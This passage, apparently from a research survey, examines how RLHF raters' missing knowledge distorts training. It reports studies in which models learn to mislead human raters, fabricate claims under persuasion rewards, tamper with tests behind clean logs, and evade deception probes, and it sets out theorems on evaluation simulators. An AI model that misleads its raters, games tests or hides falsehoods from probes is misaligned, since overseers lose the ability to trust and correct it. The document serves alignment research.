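In the earlier example of an unfamiliar claim, proving the claim to the doubtful rater would raise their chance of picking it from 27% to 88%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry learner would then score it correctly without anyone having to estimate the rater's confidence. This would work even for the rater whose 50% confidence leaves a belief model with nothing to infer. But the team has to obtain the knowledge and get raters to use it.

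### Simulated consequences

*RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) deals with advice that seems good until the user acts on it. A shopper may be delighted to hear that a television has 8K resolution, then buy it and find that it doesn't. The method has four steps.

1. A person, or a language model playing one, talks to the assistant and makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
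2. A second model, the simulator, predicts what happens next, such as whether the television has the feature the shopper needs.
3. The rater compares two such conversations, knowing how each decision turned out.
4. Training continues as usual from these comparisons.

The researchers tested this on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each user chose from three options, and only the assistant could see all the options' features. A choice that didn't meet the user's requirement scored −1, choosing nothing scored 0, and a suitable choice scored the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid. The table shows the shopping results for an assistant based on Llama 2 7B and trained with a reward model.

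| What the rater knew during training | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| The conversation and a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The same, with a weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The rater in these runs was another language model. In a test with people, 200 participants shopped with trained versions of Llama 3 8B. Right after the conversation, they were about equally satisfied with the assistant trained on immediate feedback (3.74 out of 5) and the one trained with hindsight (3.69). After they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71, respectively. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the product, was 64% for the first assistant and 23% for the second.

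This is good evidence that a rating given straight after a conversation can miss a large difference in quality. There is less evidence that the method would work with human raters during training. In a check on ten scenarios, the AI rater preferred the same store as the majority of 30 people every time, but these were simple purchases in which one missing feature determined which store was better.

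### When the simulator is wrong

The researchers argue that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate, because it never reads the conversation, so the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating.

An invented example shows how much error this allows. No television in the shop has 8K resolution. If the assistant admits this, the shopper buys nothing, which is worth 0. If it falsely claims that one does, the shopper buys a television worth −1. Suppose the simulator wrongly shows a suitable television, worth 1, with probability e. The false claim then seems to be worth

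e × 1 + (1 − e) × (−1) = 2e − 1

so the honest answer looks better whenever e is below 50%. A rater who sees only the conversation believes the claim and values it at 1. Even a poor simulator can therefore be much better than none, which fits the result for the weaker simulator in the table.

The example assumes errors are equally likely for every product. If the simulator always credits portable dishwashers with a feature they lack, e is 100% for those, and the assistant can learn to benefit from the error by recommending them, without needing to influence the simulator.

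The paper's theorem doesn't address this problem. It concerns how many steps of the future, N, the rater sees. Cutting off the rest can change the difference in value between two trajectories by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step, and γ again discounts later rewards. With γ at 0.9, the limit after 20 steps is slightly more than the full range of one step's reward, and after 50 steps it is about 5% of that range. These figures apply only if the steps shown are accurate.

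A correct simulation can also leave out something important. In one reported failure, the hindsight-trained assistant told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model had them too. The customer bought the $950 model. The rater's hindsight covered only the chosen product, so it didn't show that the customer had overpaid.

Keeping the simulator independent is harder for other kinds of work. To predict what a program will do, a simulator has to read code the assistant wrote, so a misleading comment could deceive both the rater and the simulator. Running the program is safer, but reveals only consequences that appear quickly.

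### Seeing the rest of the task

In a long task, the rater also has to work out which steps mattered. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how this judgment changes as an AI judge is shown more of the task. They used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. In one recording, an agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug away cold, took it out, heated it in the microwave and put it back. JEV, a commercial model that returns scores instead of text, rated how much each action had helped.

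| What JEV saw | Putting the cold mug away | Opening the microwave |
|---|---|---|
| Everything up to the action | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| The action's immediate result as well | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| A quarter of the remaining steps as well | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| The whole recording | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Seeing the immediate result made JEV's mistake slightly worse, so a little more information doesn't always help. Across 2,849 actions in 167 recordings, seeing the immediate result moved each action an average of 1.95 places in JEV's ranking, compared with 3.30 for seeing the whole recording.

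Liu and colleagues also trained a small model on JEV's scores to test whether the different ranking was better. The table shows how many tasks the model completed after training.

| What JEV saw | Asked whether the action helped | Asked whether the task would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything up to the action | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| The whole recording | 82.9% | 69.3% |

Hindsight helped only when JEV was asked the right question. Once JEV had seen the whole recording, the answer to "will the task succeed?" was the same for every action, so its scores barely distinguished useful actions from useless ones. Training on success or failure alone gave 72.8%, though that figure comes from another team's runs. JEV completed only 42.9% of the tasks when it chose the actions itself, so a rater may be able to recognise, in hindsight, good work that it couldn't have done itself.

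### Changing the question

The wording of a question affects people's judgments too. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* used a delivery-van game to test three ways of getting people to judge clips by the formula the learner assumes. The researchers displayed each clip's partial return or regret, taught participants to calculate it, or changed the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some participants saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which should lead them to judge by partial return. Others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which should lead them to judge by regret.

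| Intervention | Intended model | Shift in people's choices | Reward function learned from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | Partial return | Significant | Better |
| Display the number | Regret | Significant | Better |
| Teach the calculation | Partial return | Significant | Worse |
| Teach the calculation | Regret | Significant | Better |
| Teach it, then switch to another game | Partial return | Significant | Better |
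| Teach it, then switch to another game | Regret | None | Better |
| Change the question | Partial return | Small but significant | Better |
| Change the question | Regret | Not significant | Better |

The groups had about 40 people each for the first intervention and nine or ten for the others. Showing the number isn't practical in real training, because it requires the reward function the team is trying to learn. The researchers suspect that people who learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a second game were tired.

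Changing the question is easy, but the effect can be hard to predict. In a version of the game with random outcomes, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider where the van ended up. Instead, it moved people significantly towards judging the quality of the decisions.

Asking raters about immediate outcomes could keep their false forecasts out of the data, but it can't correct false beliefs about what the clip shows. The participants had all learned the game's real rules and rewards, so the study shows that people can change how they use their knowledge, but it doesn't show that the questions made up for missing knowledge.

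### Reference answers

Sometimes the team already has the answer and can give it to the rater. Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Graders should cheat*, gave AI graders information that the models being graded couldn't see, such as worked solutions, grading guidelines and descriptions of images. On 136 comparisons of answers to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, a worked solution raised the correlation between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's grades and those of human experts from 0.34 to 0.71. A program that checked only the final answers reached 0.60. The program had to treat two wrong answers as a tie, whereas a grader with the solution could judge which showed more progress.

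Human graders comparing answers to questions about images also benefited, though less than the AI graders did. The models date from 2024, and current ones should need less help with the same problems but would need it again with harder ones.

Extra information didn't remove every bias. In the image task, a preference for longer answers could account for 73% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's grading errors without the information and 64% with it. A preference for its own answers could account for 43% without it and 45% with it. Guidelines raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 88.1% to 94.4% on RewardBench, a test of how well graders predict human preferences. But the guidelines for the chat and safety questions contained more than facts. Zhou and colleagues had a model write them from examples that people had already rated, so part of the improvement may come from learning those people's tastes.

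### Raters who find support for a wrong answer

When nobody has a reference answer, a team can give raters a search engine, more time or an AI assistant. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), presented at the AAAI conference in January 2026, reports two experiments that tested how well this works.

In the larger experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They first read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was usually but not always right. They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

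People with the list of questions were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done at least as well by always accepting its answer. The list may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of its questions would help a non-expert.

People were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This also happened in the second group, who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. For example, someone who confirms one true statement in an argument may become more confident in its false conclusion.

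The experiment can't rule out that the online sources were themselves misleading. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers were also right 73% of the time, so seeing an answer may not have reduced accuracy overall. But two of those ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, so the information was evidently available to someone who searched well.

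In the other experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Afterwards, they answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 75% for the model alone. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers did better when the model's own answer was wrong, but not significantly better overall.

These results contrast with a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that study's data and found that, on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

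Simple arithmetic shows how this could produce the earlier success. Suppose people know 40% of the answers, and the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. If people accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, they get

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%

right without judging a single argument. A later model that also knows everything these people know would score 82% alone, and they would add nothing.

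The reanalysis doesn't prove that this happened. People may talk longer about questions they find hard, which would also link long conversations to wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the model doesn't explain the gains on reading comprehension in the 2022 study.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

People can still help if a team knows where the AI rater is weak. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on the task of deciding whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers was accurate. An AI rater with a search engine judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid judgments that matched the most common verdict.

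The AI rater was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI rater was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Using the human verdict only for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The team chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences it used to measure the gain, so the improvement on new data might be smaller.

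Jain and colleagues then tried to help people with the doubtful sentences. Showing search results and quotations from sources worked best. It raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI rater's verdict was right, and didn't harm it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI rater's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

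Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with majority votes from people who had seen the evidence. Practice may explain part of this rise, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, overall accuracy was 90.3% with experienced raters who had no assistance. The evidence no longer helped these raters significantly, and adding the AI rater's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A team would therefore need to keep testing whether its assistance helps as its raters improve.

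### What developers describe

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly recommends showing human raters AI-written critiques and combining the humans' labels with those of AI raters. It also warns that people may always defer to an assistant that gives them the answer with a persuasive explanation. These proposals don't establish how any company trained a released model.

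A team can use critiques, AI raters and automatic checks without explicitly modelling what a rater believes. Jain and colleagues write that developers already use human input to train AI raters and human judgments to evaluate them. The automatically checkable tasks that Lambert describes avoid the problem of rater ignorance. According to *RLHS*, companies such as Amazon that train shopping assistants on user feedback ask users about the conversation, not about how the purchase turned out.

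### Ignorant AI raters

Replacing people with AI raters doesn't remove the problem, as JEV's scores for the cold mug show. An AI rater can also be wrong about what people want. In an online discussion of the Google DeepMind work, a commenter argued that a capable enough AI system could predict what a human committee would decide, making the committee unnecessary. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues replied that developers would still need people to check whether the predictions were right.

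An AI rater's beliefs are in some ways easier to study than a person's. A team can ask it the same question 50 times. The team can also have it rate a log with one line removed and then the full log, with no memory of the first rating affecting the second, whereas a person can't forget a line they have read. Comparing the two ratings shows how that gap in knowledge changes a rating, which belief-based methods otherwise have to assume. Researchers can also look for beliefs in the model's internal activations, as in the probing studies described earlier.

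Consistent answers can still be wrong. Google DeepMind's accuracy figures imply that the AI rater made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold. More than half of its errors would therefore never have reached a person.

Finding knowledge inside a model also doesn't show that the model will use it. Liu and colleagues put JEV in situations where it held an object that it still had to clean, heat or cool before putting it away. JEV gave only a 14.6% probability to the cleaning, heating or cooling actions. When they removed the instruction to put the object away, the probability rose to 77.6%. JEV could identify the necessary step, but tended to skip it for the easier one when told to put the object away. A probe that found this kind of knowledge in a rater could therefore mislead us about the belief behind its rating.

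## When training rewards the model for shaping the rater's beliefs

Inverse reinforcement learning studies mistakes that people would make even without the algorithm. The simulated user in Reddy and colleagues' grid had the buttons mixed up before the algorithm received any data on the user's moves, and its inferences could not make the confusion worse. In RLHF, however, a rater forms beliefs by reading what the policy wrote, and training rewards the policy when those beliefs lead to approval. If a certain wording makes false claims easier to believe, the policy can learn to use it.

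This can make a belief model inaccurate even if it was accurate at the start. The earlier rater gave an unfamiliar claim a 25% chance of being true and valued truth at v = 2. Suppose the team measures the 25% correctly, but the policy then learns to present such claims more convincingly, and the rater's confidence rises to 60%. The claim now seems to the rater to be worth (2 × 0.6 − 1) × 2 = 0.4. A learner that still assumes 25% divides 0.4 by −0.5 and gets v = −0.8. This negative value implies that the rater prefers falsehoods, although only the rater's confidence has changed. To avoid this error, the team would have to keep measuring raters' beliefs during training.

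### More approval, no more correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect on people. The researchers used two models from 2023, each with about 7 billion parameters. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. The researchers knew the right answers to the questions and had an average of 34 tests for each program.

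The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and once with a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few ratings to fit a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

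New raters then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 freelancers who judged answers had three minutes for each one and access to the passage. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes for each one and could run their own tests.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
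|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, raters became less accurate than chance. Raters used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs after training, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained models' wrong arguments were more consistent, and their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that raters wrote.

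Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct reward and had raters judge 160 of the same 250 questions. Correctness rose, and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than under the flawed rewards. This is good evidence, especially for programming, that the flawed rewards caused the problem. The comparison is harder to interpret for question answering, because the correct reward depended only on the chosen answer, so the model wasn't trained to argue well, and raters often found its arguments unconvincing.

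The question-answering model was also at an unusual disadvantage because its training inputs contained the question and the two options but not the passage. It had little basis for finding the right answer, so persuasion was probably the easier way to earn reward. The effect might be smaller for a model that can look things up.

A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), measured four kinds of language in model responses: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase from the baseline. All four kinds of language became more common on the Marketplace benchmark. On a test of political neutrality, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and the other three by between 4% and 6%. These figures don't show how many readers the responses misled.

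*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studied a more extreme case, in which the reward was the change in a receiver's belief. Training made the models more persuasive but also made them fabricate more. Against stubborn receivers on one test set, a model went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. By then, models trained against stubborn receivers used false information almost every time, while those trained against neutral receivers did so 73% of the time. Raters who are harder to convince may therefore get more fabrication instead of more honesty. But ordinary RLHF also rewards qualities that raters judge correctly, so we can't infer from these results how often it would have the same effect.

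### When an assistant that shares our goals would hide something

A system might limit what people see for reasons other than being trained for approval. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, studied assistants that have no conflict of interest with the person they help. In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. In the partially observable version, each may also see things that the other doesn't.

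One of their examples reverses the earlier result about hidden error messages. The assistant can switch on logging before it tries to install CUDA, which works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and gets 0. With a log, the person runs it only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average. The assistant shares this gain, so it switches logging on. In Lang and colleagues' example, the assistant's reward depended on the rater's opinion of the log, so it had a reason to hide failures.

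Emmons and colleagues define observation interference as an action that gives the person less information than another available action with the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward. They prove that if the assistant has no private information and the person responds optimally to the assistant's actions, the two can always do as well as possible without interference. They also identify three situations in which the assistant may have a reason to interfere.

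An assistant may have a good reason to interfere with what a person sees if it knows something it can't tell them. Suppose a person is choosing from a list of ten CUDA versions and doesn't know which will work with their other software. If the assistant knows, but can only remove versions from the list, it should remove the incompatible ones. A person who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the short list than from the full one, even though each removal, taken alone, destroys information. This reason for interfering disappears if the assistant can send messages freely, although Emmons and colleagues point out that messages take effort to read and people may misunderstand them.

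The assistant may also mislead the person to learn what they prefer. In another example, it makes a choice between two ordinary computers look like a choice between an ordinary one and one built for graphics. The person picks one, and the assistant uses that choice when it later schedules jobs on its own. Most people would probably object to this test, even though it serves their interests. The test is unnecessary if the person and the assistant can communicate freely.

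Finally, less information can help people who choose imperfectly. Suppose a person has to pick one of two command options. The worse option is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual reveals the exact values. A short summary reveals only which option is better, so the person values that one at 4. If the person follows the logistic formula with β = 1, the average results are

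summary: σ(4) × 4 = 3.93

manual: ½ × σ(1) × 1 + ½ × σ(7) × 7 = 3.86

The summary does better because of the cases where the better option is worth only 1. People who know its true value pick it 73% of the time, while people who think it is worth 4 pick it 98% of the time. The advantage therefore comes from the formula's assumption that people choose less reliably when little is at stake. The calculation doesn't include the effort of reading a long manual, and Emmons and colleagues didn't test the idea on people.

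One simulation used a shopping game with five products. The person saw one of each product's two attributes. The assistant saw the other attribute for some products and could hide products from the person. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only reduced the average payoff. When it knew more, hiding more products raised the average payoff, until too much of the person's own information was lost. If the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which made the choice for the person.

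Emmons and colleagues use the word "interference" instead of "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still assign the right probabilities to what they can't see. If the policy changes between rounds, the person also needs to know how it is updated. People who rate language models rarely know the policy or how it is updated. Lang and Forré suggest extending assistance games to people with faulty beliefs, so that the theory could also cover deception.

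### Reporting the truth or predicting the verdict

A system that knows more than its raters could tell them what they missed. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train it to do so. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that uses the model to find actions whose results look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras, and the model may represent the tampering internally while the pictures it predicts show nothing wrong.

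Asking a model questions and rewarding correct answers doesn't ensure that it learns to report the truth, because people can reward only the answers they believe are correct. Whenever they are right, a model that reports the truth earns the same reward as one that predicts what people will accept. As Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates, asking the model whether it is honest doesn't help, because a model that predicts what people will accept also answers yes.

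The model and the rater may not share the same concepts. *ARC's first technical report*, published by the Alignment Research Center in 2021, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a person's. A system could predict every effect of tampering without having anything inside it that neatly matches the word "tampering".

### Mistakes that a model can learn

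Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved theorems that formalize this concern. Their model consists of variables connected by arrows that show which variables influence which. An AI system sees some of the variables and answers a question about another. An evaluator, who also sees only some of them, makes a best guess at the answer and rewards the system if its answer matches that guess.

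An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the system itself considers most likely. A football referee who believes a linesman's mistaken report and rules accordingly is honest but not truthful. A system that always answers with the evaluator's best guess is called an evaluation simulator.

The first theorem is that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every system that earns the maximum possible reward is dishonest. An evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, in some training situation, what the system can see should lead it to expect a verdict that differs from the most likely truth. The proof is that reward depends on matching the evaluator, so the system does best by giving the answer the evaluator will probably accept, even when it has worked out that the answer is false.

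Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect. If raters make random errors on 20% of questions, a true answer to a yes-or-no question earns approval 80% of the time, so honesty still earns more approval than lying. The earlier raters who thought that antibiotics cure colds were right on only 30% of the affected questions, so a false answer to one of those earns approval 70% of the time. A system that is dishonest in this sense can still tell the truth. The evaluation simulator, for example, gives true answers wherever the evaluator's verdicts are right.

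### Perfect feedback is not enough

The second theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose an engineer labels simple programs as correct or faulty and is always right. The system later judges harder programs, with flaws that the engineer would miss. Predicting whether the code works and predicting the engineer's label earn the same reward during training, and they give different answers only on the harder programs.

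According to the theorem, training may produce the evaluation simulator if the method is indifferent between systems that earn full reward, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it could produce any of them. Friedl and colleagues summarise this condition as training that depends only on the system's behaviour. Two systems that give the same answers then get the same reward, however they arrived at those answers.

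This shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, but dishonesty may still be unlikely. Training might favour honest systems, perhaps because working out whether code runs is simpler than also working out what a particular engineer would notice. It might equally favour simulators. If developers could show that training reliably favours honesty, the theorem's condition would no longer hold.

Friedl and colleagues' setting also leaves out two difficulties. They assume that the system and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so their result holds even without mismatched concepts. Their formal evaluator also decides on the right answer without being influenced by what the system says, so the theorems are about predicting beliefs, not changing them. Wen and colleagues' raters, by contrast, read the model's argument before deciding. This influence gives a system another way to earn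 reward for a false answer, but it also lets it persuade a mistaken rater of the truth.

### Two uses for a belief model

An accurate model of a rater's mistakes is useful for correcting feedback and for exploiting it. In the earlier tampered-tests example, working code is worth 3, tampering is worth −4, and the rater takes a clean log to mean the code works. Suppose the assistant can't fix the bug.

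| What the assistant does | Value as the rater sees it | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Admits that it failed | 0 | 0 |
| Tampers with the tests, and the log shows it | −1 | −4 |
| Tampers with the tests, and the log looks clean | 3 | −4 |

A learner with an accurate model of how the rater interprets each log can infer the true values from the ratings. A policy trained on those values reports its failure, whereas a policy trained on the ratings can use the same model to pick the clean log.

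Keeping the belief model away from the policy gives only limited protection. The reasoning behind Friedl and colleagues' first theorem implies that a capable enough policy trained on raters' verdicts will learn their predictable mistakes anyway. Which column of the table the policy trains on matters more. A team still has some reason to guard the belief model, because it would save effort for anyone who wanted to mislead the same people.

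The corrected score also has to stay accurate when a policy is trained to maximise it. Lang and Forré note that two things change after the learner has fitted the score. It is applied to full trajectories instead of what raters saw, and training the policy for high scores then changes which trajectories it produces. Suppose there are 100 equally common ways of tampering, and the score recognises 99 of them but gives the last one a 3. It would be 99% accurate on existing examples of tampering, but a policy trained on it could learn to tamper in the one way it misses.

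Raters' beliefs may change too. If raters discover that clean logs can hide tampering, they might start to think that a clean log is equally likely to come from working code or tampering. They would then value a clean log at 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−4) = −0.5. A learner that still assumes they trust clean logs would infer that working code is worth −0.5. Lang and Forré suggest combining their method with easy-to-hard generalisation by fitting the score only to ratings for which the belief model is correct. The team would need a way to identify those ratings, and would have to check again as the policy and the raters changed.

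### Does looking inside the model avoid the theorem?

Friedl and colleagues leave open whether training could use information from inside the system. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes the aim of eliciting latent knowledge as finding patterns in a model's activations that reliably point to the truth. Lang and Forré's foundation-model proposal also uses internal representations, but whether this avoids the theorem depends on which of the two models involved is considered.

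The proposal reads the representations of the model that scores the trajectories, not those of the policy. The policy still trains on a score for its behaviour, so the scoring model acts as an evaluator that sees more than a person does. If the scoring model makes learnable mistakes, a capable policy can learn to benefit from them. The main theorems cover question answering, but Friedl and colleagues also prove a more general lemma. If training can't distinguish the intended goal from a very different one, and doesn't favour systems that pursue one over systems that pursue the other, it may produce a system that pursues the wrong goal.

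For the scoring model, the proposal does fall outside the condition, because nobody rewards that model for its answers. The learner fits a probe to the scoring model's activations, so two models that give identical answers could produce different scores.

The proposal's conditions must still hold. The raters' beliefs must vary enough to rule out a probe that responds to what the rater would believe instead of what is true, and the stand-in must make the same mistakes as the raters. Lang and Forré's "most precarious assumption" is that such a stand-in can be built. The scoring model must also detect what the raters missed, including in the unusual trajectories that training encourages.

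Wen and colleagues' results with a probe show that success at detecting planted deception may not carry over to errors that ordinary training makes more convincing. An earlier team had used a similar probe on a model deliberately trained to write faulty programs when it saw a trigger. The probe detected those programs with a score of 99.3%, where 50% is chance. Wen and colleagues' best version did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF. That model may not have represented its programs as faulty, in which case there was nothing for a probe to find. Lang and Forré assume a much more capable scoring model, so this wasn't a test of their proposal.

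A team would have to use the policy's internal representations in training to take the policy itself outside the theorem's condition. Friedl and colleagues mention feedback from interpretability methods as future work. Such training would reward the policy for activations that a probe classifies as honest. The policy could earn that reward by becoming honest or by representing its falsehoods in a way the probe doesn't detect.
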